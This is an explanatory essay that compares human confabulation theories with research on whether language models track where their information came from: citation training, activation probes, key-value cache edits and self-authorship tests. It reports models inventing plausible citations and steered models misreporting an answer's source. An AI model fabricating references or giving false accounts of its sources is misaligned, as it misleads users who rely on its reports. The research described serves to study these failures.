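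Results for factual questions are less clear in patients who act on their confabulations. Only seven of Nahum and colleagues' ten spontaneous confabulators have scores on Dalla Barba's questionnaire. They gave an average of 1.3 false answers to its general-knowledge part, compared with 0.5 for the other patients. With so few patients and errors, this difference could be due to chance. On questions about personal events and current circumstances, the averages were 8.7 and 4.5. Without the questions about orientation, such as where the patient was, they fell to 4.3 and 1.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

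Schnider's main complaint is that strategic-retrieval theories explain confabulation as a failed memory check but do not specify what the brain checks for when it decides whether a memory is true.

### Deciding which memories belong to now

In Schnider's own theory, the brain checks whether a memory refers to the present, a process he calls "orbitofrontal reality filtering". On this view, the accountant's memory of a meeting could be genuine, but he acted on it because his brain failed to mark it as irrelevant to today.

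Schnider and his colleagues tested the idea with a picture task. A person watches a long series of pictures and says "yes" whenever one appears for a second time. Familiarity is enough for this first run, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. Later the person sees the same pictures in a new order and must say "yes" only to repeats within the second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so the person must sense whether they have already seen it in this run or only in the first.

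The researchers measure the difficulty with a score for temporal context confusion, or TCC:

TCC = FP₂ / H₂ − FP₁ / H₁

Here H is the number of repeats that a person correctly recognises, and FP is the number of false positives, meaning pictures that the person calls repeats on their first appearance in a run. The small numbers refer to the first and second runs. In an invented example, Paul recognises 30 repeats in the first run and makes 3 false positives. In the second run he recognises 25 repeats and makes 15 false positives:

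TCC = 15/25 − 3/30 = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

Dividing by the hits and subtracting the first run's ratio helps separate this confusion from generally poor memory, because a patient who remembers badly in both runs may score near zero.

In the early studies, every spontaneous confabulator scored at least 0.3, and every healthy person and non-confabulating patient scored lower. Nahum and colleagues later found averages of 0.52 in spontaneous confabulators and 0.18 in other patients with amnesia, but the two groups overlapped. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen spontaneous confabulator would score higher than a randomly chosen patient from the other group nearly nine times in ten.

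A longer version of the task tested whether the confabulators' problem was that new pictures made too weak an impression on them. Patients did four runs with breaks of 1, 5 and 30 minutes. Spontaneous confabulators and other amnesic patients recognised about the same number of repeats, so both groups took in new information about equally badly. But the confabulators' false positives rose steeply from run to run, because they kept mistaking pictures from earlier runs for repeats, even after the 30-minute break. The other patients made about as few false positives as healthy people.

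Performance also followed the course of the illness. Schnider's group observed eight spontaneous confabulators over five years. Seven eventually stopped confabulating and began to perform normally on the second run, while the eighth continued to confabulate and to fail it. Other tests of memory and planning did not track recovery nearly as well. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison between groups because each patient serves as their own control, though eight patients is a small sample.

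Schnider connects the filter to extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. The hospitalised psychiatrist in one of his cases kept leaving therapy to see her patients, although she never found any. Nahum and colleagues tested this kind of learning by asking patients to predict which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. Every few trials no disc appeared, which meant it had moved to the other face. Spontaneous confabulators stuck with the old face after 74% of these trials, compared with 24% for the other patients. Schnider reports that in an earlier study such patients were as good as other amnesic patients at learning where the disc was. In Nahum and colleagues' study the two groups differed on that measure too, so the confabulators may have difficulty with more than giving up an old expectation.

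The filter may work before people know what they are remembering. In healthy people, brain activity in response to pictures from the earlier run differs after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while activity related to recognition differs after about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider argues that this order explains why confabulators are so certain, because a memory that has passed the filter already counts as real when it becomes conscious and does not seem to need checking. However, the timings come from healthy volunteers, and the explanation for patients is still a hypothesis.

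### Is reality filtering a kind of source monitoring?

The picture task resembles a source-memory test, because a person has to tell whether they saw a picture in the present run or the earlier one, and the two runs are different sources. Schnider accepts that the tasks have a similar structure but argues for several reasons that they measure different abilities. Source-memory tasks require conscious effort, while healthy people do his task easily and intuitively. Source-memory tasks activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, while his task activates the orbitofrontal cortex. He also cites the study of G.S. as evidence that performance on source tasks did not predict spontaneous confabulation.

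The argument about effort is the weakest. On Johnson's account, most source judgements are quick and need little thought, so a task can feel easy and still involve source monitoring. The evidence from G.S. has the limits already mentioned. The difference in brain areas is more persuasive, especially because healthy people doing the picture task activate the area where damage most often causes the disorder.

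Schnider also distinguishes source monitoring from reality filtering on grounds that don't depend on these findings. Knowing a memory's source means knowing which past episode it belongs to, while filtering reality only requires knowing whether the memory applies now. Someone may not know which year they last fed a baby and still be sure that they have no baby to feed today. People with ordinary amnesia seem to be in roughly this position, since they can't say when things happened but don't act on old duties.

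One could count "now" and "not now" as sources, which would make the disagreement partly about words. But poor performance on standard source tests would then be little evidence about confabulation, because those tests concern the past. The evidence for a source monitoring theory broad enough to cover Schnider's results would come from his task, not from the tests of speakers, words and pictures that made the idea influential.

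### A disturbed sense of personal time

Dalla Barba and La Corte agree that confabulators are confused about time but offer a different explanation. They distinguish two ways of being conscious of something. "Knowing consciousness" deals with impersonal knowledge, such as who was president or what a pen is for. "Temporal consciousness" lets people remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and foresee their future. It normally picks out unique things, such as the particular pen someone bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque.

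On this account, amnesic patients with severe damage to both hippocampi have lost temporal consciousness, so they have no experience of remembering and don't confabulate. Confabulators still have temporal consciousness, but they experience the wrong material as unique personal events, usually by mistaking habits and repeated events for single episodes. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome. When a doctor asked how her illness began, she gave an answer that would have made sense from a child, saying that she had had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

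In the studies they review, bizarre or fantastic stories accounted for less than 5% of confabulations. Most are so plausible that only someone who knows the patient's circumstances can spot them. Another patient, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend. He explained that the friend was the sick one, but that the neurologist had noticed MG also had problems and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

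The best evidence for a disturbance of time is that patients confabulate about more than the past. In tests, 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage confabulated about their past, their present situation and their future. A patient might say, for example, that he would be going to work the next day, although he no longer had a job. A pure source-monitoring account has difficulty explaining this, because a plan for tomorrow has no past event whose source the patient could misjudge. Johnson could answer that the plan rests on a memory of working that the patient has placed in the wrong period, but the main error would then still be about time rather than about what was real or imagined.

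Researchers disagree about whether confabulation depends on a working hippocampus, as the theory requires. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulators, none of whom had hippocampal damage, and another 28 cases with normal hippocampi. Schnider replies that some spontaneous confabulators have had very extensive hippocampal damage, and that people with severe amnesia can still confabulate.

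Schnider also objects that the theory is based mainly on observing patients and comes with no experiment that could test it. His own results are compatible with it, and one seems to support it. Spontaneous confabulators had trouble telling apart short, overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds, while other amnesic patients did not. He considers the meaning of this finding unclear, because a poor sense of seconds could accompany confusion about decades without causing it.

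### Wishes and combined deficits

Some researchers think motivation shapes confabulations, because the false version is often more pleasant than the truth. A patient who believes he is at work, for example, doesn't have to think of himself as ill. But other patients confabulate about unwanted duties or disasters. One of Nahum and colleagues' patients believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and regularly visited him.

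In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy people the repeated picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs. In the second run, participants correctly rejected 96.2% of pleasant pictures and 96.7% of neutral ones on their first appearance, and the brain response associated with the filter was about equally strong for both. This suggests that pleasantness alone does not get a memory past the filter. However, seeing a pleasant photograph is very different from believing that one is healthy and employed, so the study leaves open whether wishes influence which memories come to a patient's mind.

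Another possibility is that confabulation requires both amnesia and frontal damage, which Psychiatric Times describes as the "dual-lesion" hypothesis. The amnesia leaves the patient with poor memories, and the frontal damage makes it hard to control or correct them. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the best predictor of false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire was a test of mental flexibility in which patients alternate between numbers and letters. It accounted for 70% of the variation among 19 patients.

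That result concerns false answers in general. Tests of planning and control have not reliably distinguished patients who act on their confabulations from others with equally severe amnesia. Nahum and colleagues classified patients best by combining two measures, errors on the face task and poor recall after a long delay, which together put 93% of them in the right group.

### What source monitoring can explain about patients

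Source errors are common in confabulation. A patient gets the origin of a memory wrong by remembering a conversation about a trip as the trip itself, or by turning years of routine into a particular event last Tuesday. Johnson's account explains how such memories can seem genuine without any intent to deceive. It also explains why a confabulation may contain many true details, since a person can remember the content well and still attach it to the wrong occasion.

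Poor source monitoring cannot produce confabulation by itself, because too many people have poor source memory and do not confabulate. The source-monitoring account is also weak on factual errors, where the patient may never have had a source in mind, and on explanations that patients make up under questioning. *Stranger than Fiction* calls Henry's claim that he had been married for four months a primary confabulation and his claim that his children were adopted a secondary one, because he produced it to defend the first. He may have misplaced a memory of being newly married, but a theory of misattribution would have to add some process of invention to explain the adoption claim.

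Poor source monitoring may even be a result of the disorder rather than its cause. Schnider suggests that when the filter fails, the brain stores passing thoughts as though they were part of reality. The next day, the patient remembers attending a meeting they only imagined. A source test would then detect a genuine failure of reality monitoring. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow patients from soon after their injury and see which fails first, the sense of what is current or the ability to tell imagined events from real ones.

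## Does a language model keep any record of where its information came from?

Researchers can record a language model's activations while it answers, change them and see what happens to the output. They cannot examine a patient's memory this directly to check whether it still holds the source of a false story. In language models, they have looked for traces of the training document behind a fact and of whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. Models appear to keep very little information about the training document, but their activations carry a fairly clear trace of whether an answer came from the context. In simple tests, a model's report of its source depends on such a trace.

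### What training does with a document

Pretraining changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of texts, works out how the weights would have to move to predict each text better, and averages the results. In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here B is the number of texts in the batch, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each g is the gradient for one text, the direction in which the prediction error for that text rises fastest. Only the average of these gradients is used to change the weights. Many different batches could produce the same average, just as 5 and 7 have the same average as 4 and 8, and the next batch changes the same weights again. A common fact affects the weights through thousands of such steps, mixed with everything else in the documents that mention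 it. The procedure doesn't store a list of documents or a pointer from a fact to any of them.

Even people who have the training data struggle to trace a model's knowledge of a fact back to its source. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes how to do this as an open research question. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) presents TrackStar, a method that uses gradients to search a large collection of web pages for the texts behind an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. TrackStar beat earlier gradient methods, but BM25, a standard word-matching search formula, was still better at finding texts that state the fact. Part of the reason is that a text can influence a model's answer without stating it. "The document the model learned this from" could therefore mean a text that states the fact or one that most affects the answer. These two groups of texts overlap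 only partly, although the overlap grows as models improve.

A model might still keep some trace of having seen a text. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in five Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. They scored texts by how the activations shifted between a run with context and a run without it. The probability that a text from the training data would score higher than one from outside it was between 0.505 and 0.510, where 0.5 means the score is useless. A similar test on the model OLMo-2 gave 0.508, but it was only large enough to reliably detect a value of about 0.57. These tests could have missed a faint trace, or one that a different measure might find.

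### Traces of when a model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, did find a trace, though a coarser one. They trained a small Llama model on facts about 16,000 historical figures under invented names, such as that "sjdhf" was born in the first century BC. The training had six stages, each about different people. Afterwards, a probe on the model's activations could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not trained on. With extra training, the model itself could identify which of two stages a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy on names outside that extra training. Differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the effect.

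The signal depends on more than when the model first saw a name. When the researchers repeated an early stage at the end of training, its names moved to the "recent" end of the scale, and training longer on a stage moved its names in the same direction. A model that relied on this signal could therefore misclassify a fact as recent because it had trained on that fact more.

The signal was also much weaker for individual texts. In another experiment, each person appeared in both of two training stages but with different questions, so a probe had to identify the stage from the question. It was right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After further training on all the data mixed together, the signal for questions disappeared, while the probe's accuracy for people's names fell to about 63%, still above chance. Ordinary pretraining also mixes its documents. A pretrained model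 may therefore retain something about how recently and how often it was trained on a topic, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a usable record of single documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also do not know whether models ever use the signal without extra training.

### Teaching a model to cite its training data

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to supply the missing record by labelling every document. The researchers used 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with an identifier built from the surnames it contained, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the labelled documents, then taught it to answer questions and cite an identifier. This second stage used only half of the documents, so the researchers could test whether the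 model would cite the other half.

The model identified sources more accurately when the identifier came after every sentence in its training documents. Its first choice of identifier was then correct for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. It did poorly when each document had only one identifier, at the start or end. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question concerns only one fact. With a single identifier at the end, the model did better if it first recited the rest of the document after its answer, presumably because this supplied more of the text that had come before the identifier in training.

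Source amnesia is an imperfect comparison. The frontal patients who learned obscure facts had been present when someone told them, so they had a time and place to forget, but most training gives a model no source identifier to remember. When the text does include one, the difficulty resembles what Dodson and Schacter call a failure of feature binding, in which the fact and its setting are never joined in one memory.

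Labels at the end of a text worked no better on real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used titles to identify Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that were new to the models. After they appended the title to each stretch of text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got only 2.4% of its citations right on questions about the scientific papers, and the same percentage on questions about the fictional documents. Adding more labels within a document helped only slightly.

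A method called Active Indexing trains the model to link documents' titles and contents in both directions. Some of the added training text asks about the contents of a document named by its title, and some answers a question from several documents and cites each of them. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents. It also required about seven times as much synthetic text as original text.

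A further test shows that a model can learn a link between a document and its title and still often fail to use it. After many rounds of training with appended titles, the model could name the title of a fictional document 74.6% of the time when given the full text. When given only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time, which Active Indexing raised to 54.2%. People have a milder version of this problem, since a vague cue may fail to bring back a memory of an event that a better cue would.

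The model was probably not just guessing titles from the subject of the question, because for more than 90% of the questions about the fictional documents, some other title was closer in meaning to the question and answer than the true one. Even where the title gave the least help, 40.0% of the citations were right. The training seems to create links between facts and documents, but these links reflect the citations the model was trained to give, not necessarily where a fact first appeared in its training. A model may have learned something from Wikipedia long before researchers trained it to cite the right article.

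### Why citations from memory go wrong

A language model citing from memory produces the reference token by token, like any other text, rather than looking it up in a catalogue, so it can write a plausible title whether or not a suitable document exists.

Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which had no training in their method. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93.0 out of 100, but none of its citations named the right paper. On Wikipedia questions, 23.0% of its citations supported what it had said, most likely because a Wikipedia title is usually the name of the subject and so is much easier to guess from the question than the title of a scientific paper. GPT-4.1 was at some disadvantage because it could write any title, while software restricted the Qwen models to titles that existed. It also graded its own answers on the papers, so the score of 93.0 may be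 too high.

People do something similar when they credit a half-remembered claim to a newspaper whose politics it matches. In the references to real papers that Topaz and colleagues collected, the models got the journal and year right much more often than the full list of authors, which suggests that these references were also partly inferred. Restricting a model to a list of real titles stops it from inventing a paper, but it can still choose the wrong one.

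### Did the answer come from the context or the weights?

Telling the context apart from parametric knowledge should be easier, since the context is part of the model's input as it answers. Telling its own words from a user's within that context is a separate problem, and Ranjan and colleagues found that whether a model can do this depends on how the conversation is structured.

An outside observer often can't tell which source a model used. If a passage says that Paris is the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", the answer may have come from the passage or from the model's memory. Yu and colleagues call this the attribution blind spot. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the passage makes the two sources disagree, so the answer can show which one the model followed. In one set of 120 questions that a Llama model could answer from memory, it followed the altered passage 75 times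 and its memory 37 times, and gave some other answer 8 times. But this test only shows what the model does when the sources disagree, not where the original "Paris" came from.

The same problem affects software that tries to identify which parts of a context contributed to an answer. This software typically removes passages and measures how much the answer's probability falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage explaining that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage barely lowers the answer's probability, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

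They tested four of these methods by fine-tuning models on one set of cybersecurity texts and holding back another. They asked the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages in the context, three from each set. Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked as most important. When the researchers used the methods' scores to separate passages the model had trained on from those it had not, the best method got 52% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

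That is a hard test for methods that weren't designed to give such labels, and Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule to convert scores into labels. The labels also record only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, and a model may still use a familiar passage when given it. The result is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a passage played no part, but it doesn't show whether the model's activations distinguish the two sources.

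### Reading the source from activations

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples in which only one source, the passage or the model's memory, could supply the answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, uses passages from Wikipedia. For each name in a passage, they prompted the model in three ways to supply the name without seeing the passage. If the model succeeded even once, they counted the name as known and deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model failed every time, they left the name in the passage and removed a different one, so the model had to read the name from the text. They ended each passage with an unfinished sentence that called for the name.

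They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the results with macro-F1. For each source, this combines precision P, the share of the probe's verdicts for that source that are right, with recall R, the share of that source's examples that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on activations at the end of the name, and 0.92 to 0.93 on activations at the first token of the answer. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording only partly explains the probes' scores.

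The probes could have earned these scores largely by detecting repetition rather than tracking sources, because in AttriWiki an answer from the context is always a name that appears in the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by putting the right answer into an unrelated passage. The score of a simple probe fell to 0.724, and that of a more complex one fell to 0.541, barely above chance. So repetition explains part of the result, and for the complex probe perhaps most of it. The simple probe did not just detect whether a passage was present, however. When a model was given an irrelevant passage and asked questions it could already answer, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

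Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. When a model needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, the error rate was up to about 70% higher. When the model needed the passage but relied on memory, the error rate was about 30% higher. Both increases are relative, and the larger one is partly due to the test's design, because a name taken from an irrelevant passage is almost certain to be wrong. Models also gave many wrong answers when they used the right source.

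### What happens when a model reports its source

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses when asked about it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reports about its sources depend on such information. They edited the model's internal state after it answered a question but before it was asked where the answer came from.

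They edited the key-value cache. As a model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, called a key and a value. It uses the keys to find earlier tokens relevant to the current one, and draws information from their values. The cache stores both lists so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. A token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different ones after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow.

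The experiment used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 155 facts about such things as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. Each model read a one-sentence document and then answered a question. Its instructions were to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. Then came a question about where the answer had come from, to which the model had to reply "context" or "knowledge". For the capital of France, the expected results were:

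| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by looking back at the document for the answer. It could also compare the answer with its own knowledge, since "Tokyo" is unlikely to have come from its knowledge of France. Or it could use a trace left in the cache when it answered. The reports should respond differently to the edits in each case.

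The results contradicted the explanation that a model looks back at the document to report where its answer came from. After a model had read the false sentence and answered "Tokyo", the researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, leaving the notes on the question and answer alone. The model still reported "context". In the reverse test, the researchers inserted the sentence saying that Paris is the capital after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and the model still reported "knowledge". None of these edits changed any report in the four models, although the models could quote the replacement documents when asked.

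Next, the researchers paired runs in which the question and answer were identical but the model's reports of where the answer came from differed. In one run the model had read that the capital of France is Paris, and in the other it had read about snow. The researchers copied the notes on the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document in place. Every report now matched the run that the notes came from. With the sentence about Paris in its context, the model said that "Paris" came from its own knowledge, and with only the sentence about snow, it said that "Paris" came from the document. Copying notes between runs with the same kind of document didn't change the reports. The answer was "Paris" throughout, so the change can't be explained by the model comparing its answer with stored knowledge either.

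The results were almost as clear with longer Wikipedia paragraphs, where between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the copied notes.

### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the notes that mattered. In the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference d between the values after a supporting document and the values after an irrelevant one. They added this difference to the values in other conversations, or subtracted it:

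new value = old value ± α × d

The number α sets the strength of the change. After an irrelevant document, adding the difference with α = 2 changed every "knowledge" report to "context". After a false document, subtracting it with α = 3 changed every "context" report to "knowledge". Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1% of reports in these tests. The researchers calculated the difference from some kinds of fact and tested it on others, so a difference calculated partly from facts about capitals could change reports about painters.

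The steered models could still quote the document and repeat their answer. So a model could attribute "Tokyo" to its own knowledge even though it could still read the sentence naming Tokyo as the capital. Johnson's account of human source monitoring includes a slower check that might catch such a mistake, such as finding a train ticket that confirms a memory. These models showed no sign of such a check, but a forced choice between two words gave them little opportunity for one. The researchers had also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the Qwen models can do before they reply.

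Applying the same change earlier, while the model was reading the question and answering, also affected its answers. Steering towards memory switched 71% of answers in one model and 51% in the other from the document's version to the remembered one. Steering towards the document switched 85% and 73% the other way. In both cases, the steering went against the model's instructions. Yu and colleagues got a comparable result in OLMo-2 with a different method, switching 215 of 500 answers that had initially come from memory. The trace seems to have some connection with how a model chooses its source.

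### Was the document used or merely available?

The experiments establish that source reports depend on a trace, but not that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which both the answer and the source report matched the table, which were 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions and 81% to 82% in the worst one. The percentages for copying and steering apply to these runs, which mostly involved short facts, one-sentence documents and a single wording of the source question. Larger models, or models that work through long search results, might behave differently.

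Even a report that matched the table could be wrong about what caused the answer. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" could have answered "Paris" without the document. Its report of "context" matched the table, but nobody knows whether the document affected its answer in that run. The trace might record that the document offered an answer, that the model took its answer from the document, or some of both.

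Availability seems to matter. In three of the four models, copying only the notes on the question changed at least 75% of the reports, while copying only the notes on the answer changed no more than 3%. The model completes its notes on the question before it produces the first word of the answer, so much of the trace must concern what it found in the document or which source it was about to use. The effect of steering on answers is consistent with the model still choosing a source, but steering could also make the document seem more or less relevant.

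Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the same false document and changing only whether the instructions favoured the document or memory. The resulting difference in values could also alter reports. But the models gave different answers under the two instructions, so the difference in values reflected the words of the answer as well as their source.

De Boer and colleagues' statement that language models lack robust source tracking is therefore too broad. It is about right for training documents, where a model may have no usable link back to the source and generates a citation that fits. But these models do have a trace of whether information came from the context or from knowledge learned in training, and they use it when they report a source.

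That trace may do little to prevent fabrication. In both AttriWiki and the cache experiments, the model could either recall an answer or read one in the context, so neither tested what happens when a model has to make something up. If a model reported that an answer came from its own knowledge, that would be as true of an invented thesis title as of a remembered capital. LLaMA-2 could correctly have said that its description of detritivores came from its own knowledge and still had no paper to cite.

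## Can a model tell its own words from someone else's?

If a model mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said, it may build on the guess as though the user had confirmed it. The markers between turns are the most obvious clue to who wrote what, but they aren't always enough, because a model's turn may repeat a user's word or contain prefilled text that the model didn't write.

Ranjan and colleagues tested reality monitoring in six open models with a task psychologists had used with people. Four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

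### Words supplied and words made up

The word pairs came from the lists that psychologists use in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure. The model either received both words of a pair and had to copy the second, or received only the first and had to make up the second. It then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

The turn markers could not show whether the model had copied the second word or made it up, because the word appeared in the model's own turn either way. The model had to check whether the user's message had contained the word or a blank.

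In the first experiment, the models judged each word either in the same reply or two turns later. All six correctly identified every one of their own words, but their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of supplied words right when it did everything in one reply and 100% when it took the steps one turn at a time. The smaller of the two standard Gemma models got only 47.9% right in the turn-by-turn version.

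The perfect scores on self-generated words don't by themselves show that a model can tell its own words from supplied ones, because a model that always answered "internal" would also get them. The small Gemma model partly followed this pattern, calling about half of the supplied words its own as well.

### Failing to copy a word

Some mistakes happened before the model judged the source, when it wrote down a different second word from the one it had received. If a user supplies "highway" and the model writes "road", "internal" fairly describes where "road" came from, but the experiment counts that answer as an error.

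The small Gemma model's results show why copying errors and attribution errors need separate scores. In the one-reply version, the model copied only 53 of 144 supplied words correctly but identified the source correctly for all 53. In the turn-by-turn version, it copied 129 correctly but identified the source correctly for only 53.5% of them.

### Judging the source later

In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They then saw the first word of each pair and judged where the second word had come from. Each model did 200 runs per condition.

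The models now did better on supplied words, identifying 76.3% of them correctly, compared with 38.5% of their own. The signal detection measures used for human source judgements show how much of this reflects an ability to tell the sources apart. The hit rate H is 0.3846, and the false-alarm rate F is what remains after the correct answers on supplied words, 1 − 0.7634 = 0.2366. The corresponding z values are −0.293 and −0.717:

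d' = −0.293 − (−0.717) = 0.42

c = −(−0.293 − 0.717) / 2 = 0.51

A d' of 0.42 is poor discrimination, and the positive c means that the models leaned towards answering "external", which they did about 69% of the time. A model that answered "external" at random 69% of the time would correctly label 69% of supplied words and 31% of its own. The six models together did only about 7 percentage points better on each.

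Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's theory, in which memories of perceived things carry more perceptual and contextual detail. Judging by the pooled figures, a simpler explanation for most of that advantage is that the models were biased toward one of the two answers.

These averages also describe none of the models well. Without feedback, most had a d' close to zero, but Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A flawless run would get 2.77 after 10 pairs and 3.38 after 20, given the correction for perfect scores, so Llama 3.3 was fairly good at the task. At the other extreme, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to run at lower numerical precision called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs.

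Copying failures explain little of the poor performance this time. When models had copied a supplied word correctly, they identified its source correctly only 79.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% when they had not.

The delay also differed from that in a human memory experiment because the earlier turns stayed in the conversation. A model could in principle check whether the user had supplied a word or left a blank, as a person could with a transcript. However, the researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the beginning of some longer conversations may have been unavailable. When the earlier turns were available, the errors suggest that the models failed to find or use them. The models in the cache experiments were much better at reporting whether an answer came from a document or from memory, but they had only one fact to deal with and answered immediately.

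### What feedback changed

In half of the runs, each new message began by stating whether the model's previous response was correct. This feedback brought accuracy to 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for the models' own words. It removed the models' overall preference for answering "external" (pooled c fell to about zero) but did not make them better at telling the sources apart (d' fell to 0.33).

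Individual models reacted very differently. In the runs with 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a d' of 2.28, while the small Gemma model dropped to −0.95. The Gemma model tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. A score this far below zero suggests that it could partly distinguish the two sources but reversed the labels.

Llama 3.3 became more accurate, but its confidence became a worse guide to its mistakes. Its type 2 AUC fell to 0.34, so a correct judgement had only about a one-in-three chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. That figure combines both kinds of word, and for supplied words alone, confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without it. The overall score can still fall below 0.5 if a model is more confident about the kind of word it gets wrong more often. A user who didn't already know which kind each word was would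 still find the ratings misleading.

The other models' confidence also barely differed between right and wrong answers. The average difference was 0.001 points on the six-point scale across all runs that contained both. Feedback also made copying worse. In the shorter runs, it nearly quadrupled the odds that a model would write down the wrong word.

### How the models compare with people

People who did a similar task with these word pairs also showed an externalisation bias. Their accuracy was well above chance but far from perfect. The models were more accurate than people when they judged a word immediately, and mostly less accurate when they judged it later.

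People and models may show a similar bias for different reasons. People think of a closely related word with little effort, so they should find it harder to recognise later as their own. In the models, the closeness of the relation between two words made almost no difference to source judgements, and in the first experiment closer pairs were slightly easier to copy. Ranjan and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative because the human studies had different designs and numbers of trials.

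### Recognising whose turn it is

A simpler test is to ask a model who wrote a whole message when the turn markers give the answer. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 25 open models. They presented each of a set of short, neutral texts as the assistant's message, the user's message or the system message, where developers usually put their instructions. The models had not generated these texts, so the test measured only whether they could use the turn markers.

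Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% when the text was in its own turn and at most 7% when it was in someone else's. Seven of the 25 models passed the test, which required a difference of only 10 percentage points. Scores on a benchmark of hard science questions did not predict which models recognised their own turns.

The researchers also compared the models' activations. In 13 models, the same text produced clearly different activations in the assistant's turn than in the other two positions. These 13 included all seven models that passed. The other six did not use this difference to answer the question.

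Li and colleagues edited this pattern in six of the successful models. When they gave the assistant's message the pattern of a user's message, the models almost stopped claiming it as their own. The opposite edit made models claim a user's message more often, though in one case only slightly. The edits did not affect the models' ability to report the last number in the message or to multiply two numbers.

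The pattern also influenced behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, a message said that its author would choose the secret number. Editing the pattern could make a model switch from choosing the number to guessing it, or vice versa.

Recognition could depend on small formatting details. The software normally puts an empty space for reasoning at the start of Qwen3.8-27B's earlier messages. When the researchers left out this space and the model answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming its own message fell from 79% to 10%.

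A model can also receive information that doesn't arrive as a separate turn in the conversation. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) let one copy of a model read a second copy's key-value cache. In about half of its answers, the first copy gave the priority assigned to the second copy as its own, even though the cache contained the second copy's name. It never did this when the second copy sent a signed text message instead.

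### Disowning a planted word

Labels don't help a model identify its own words when someone else has written the words in its turn. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could still recognise that a word was not theirs. Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

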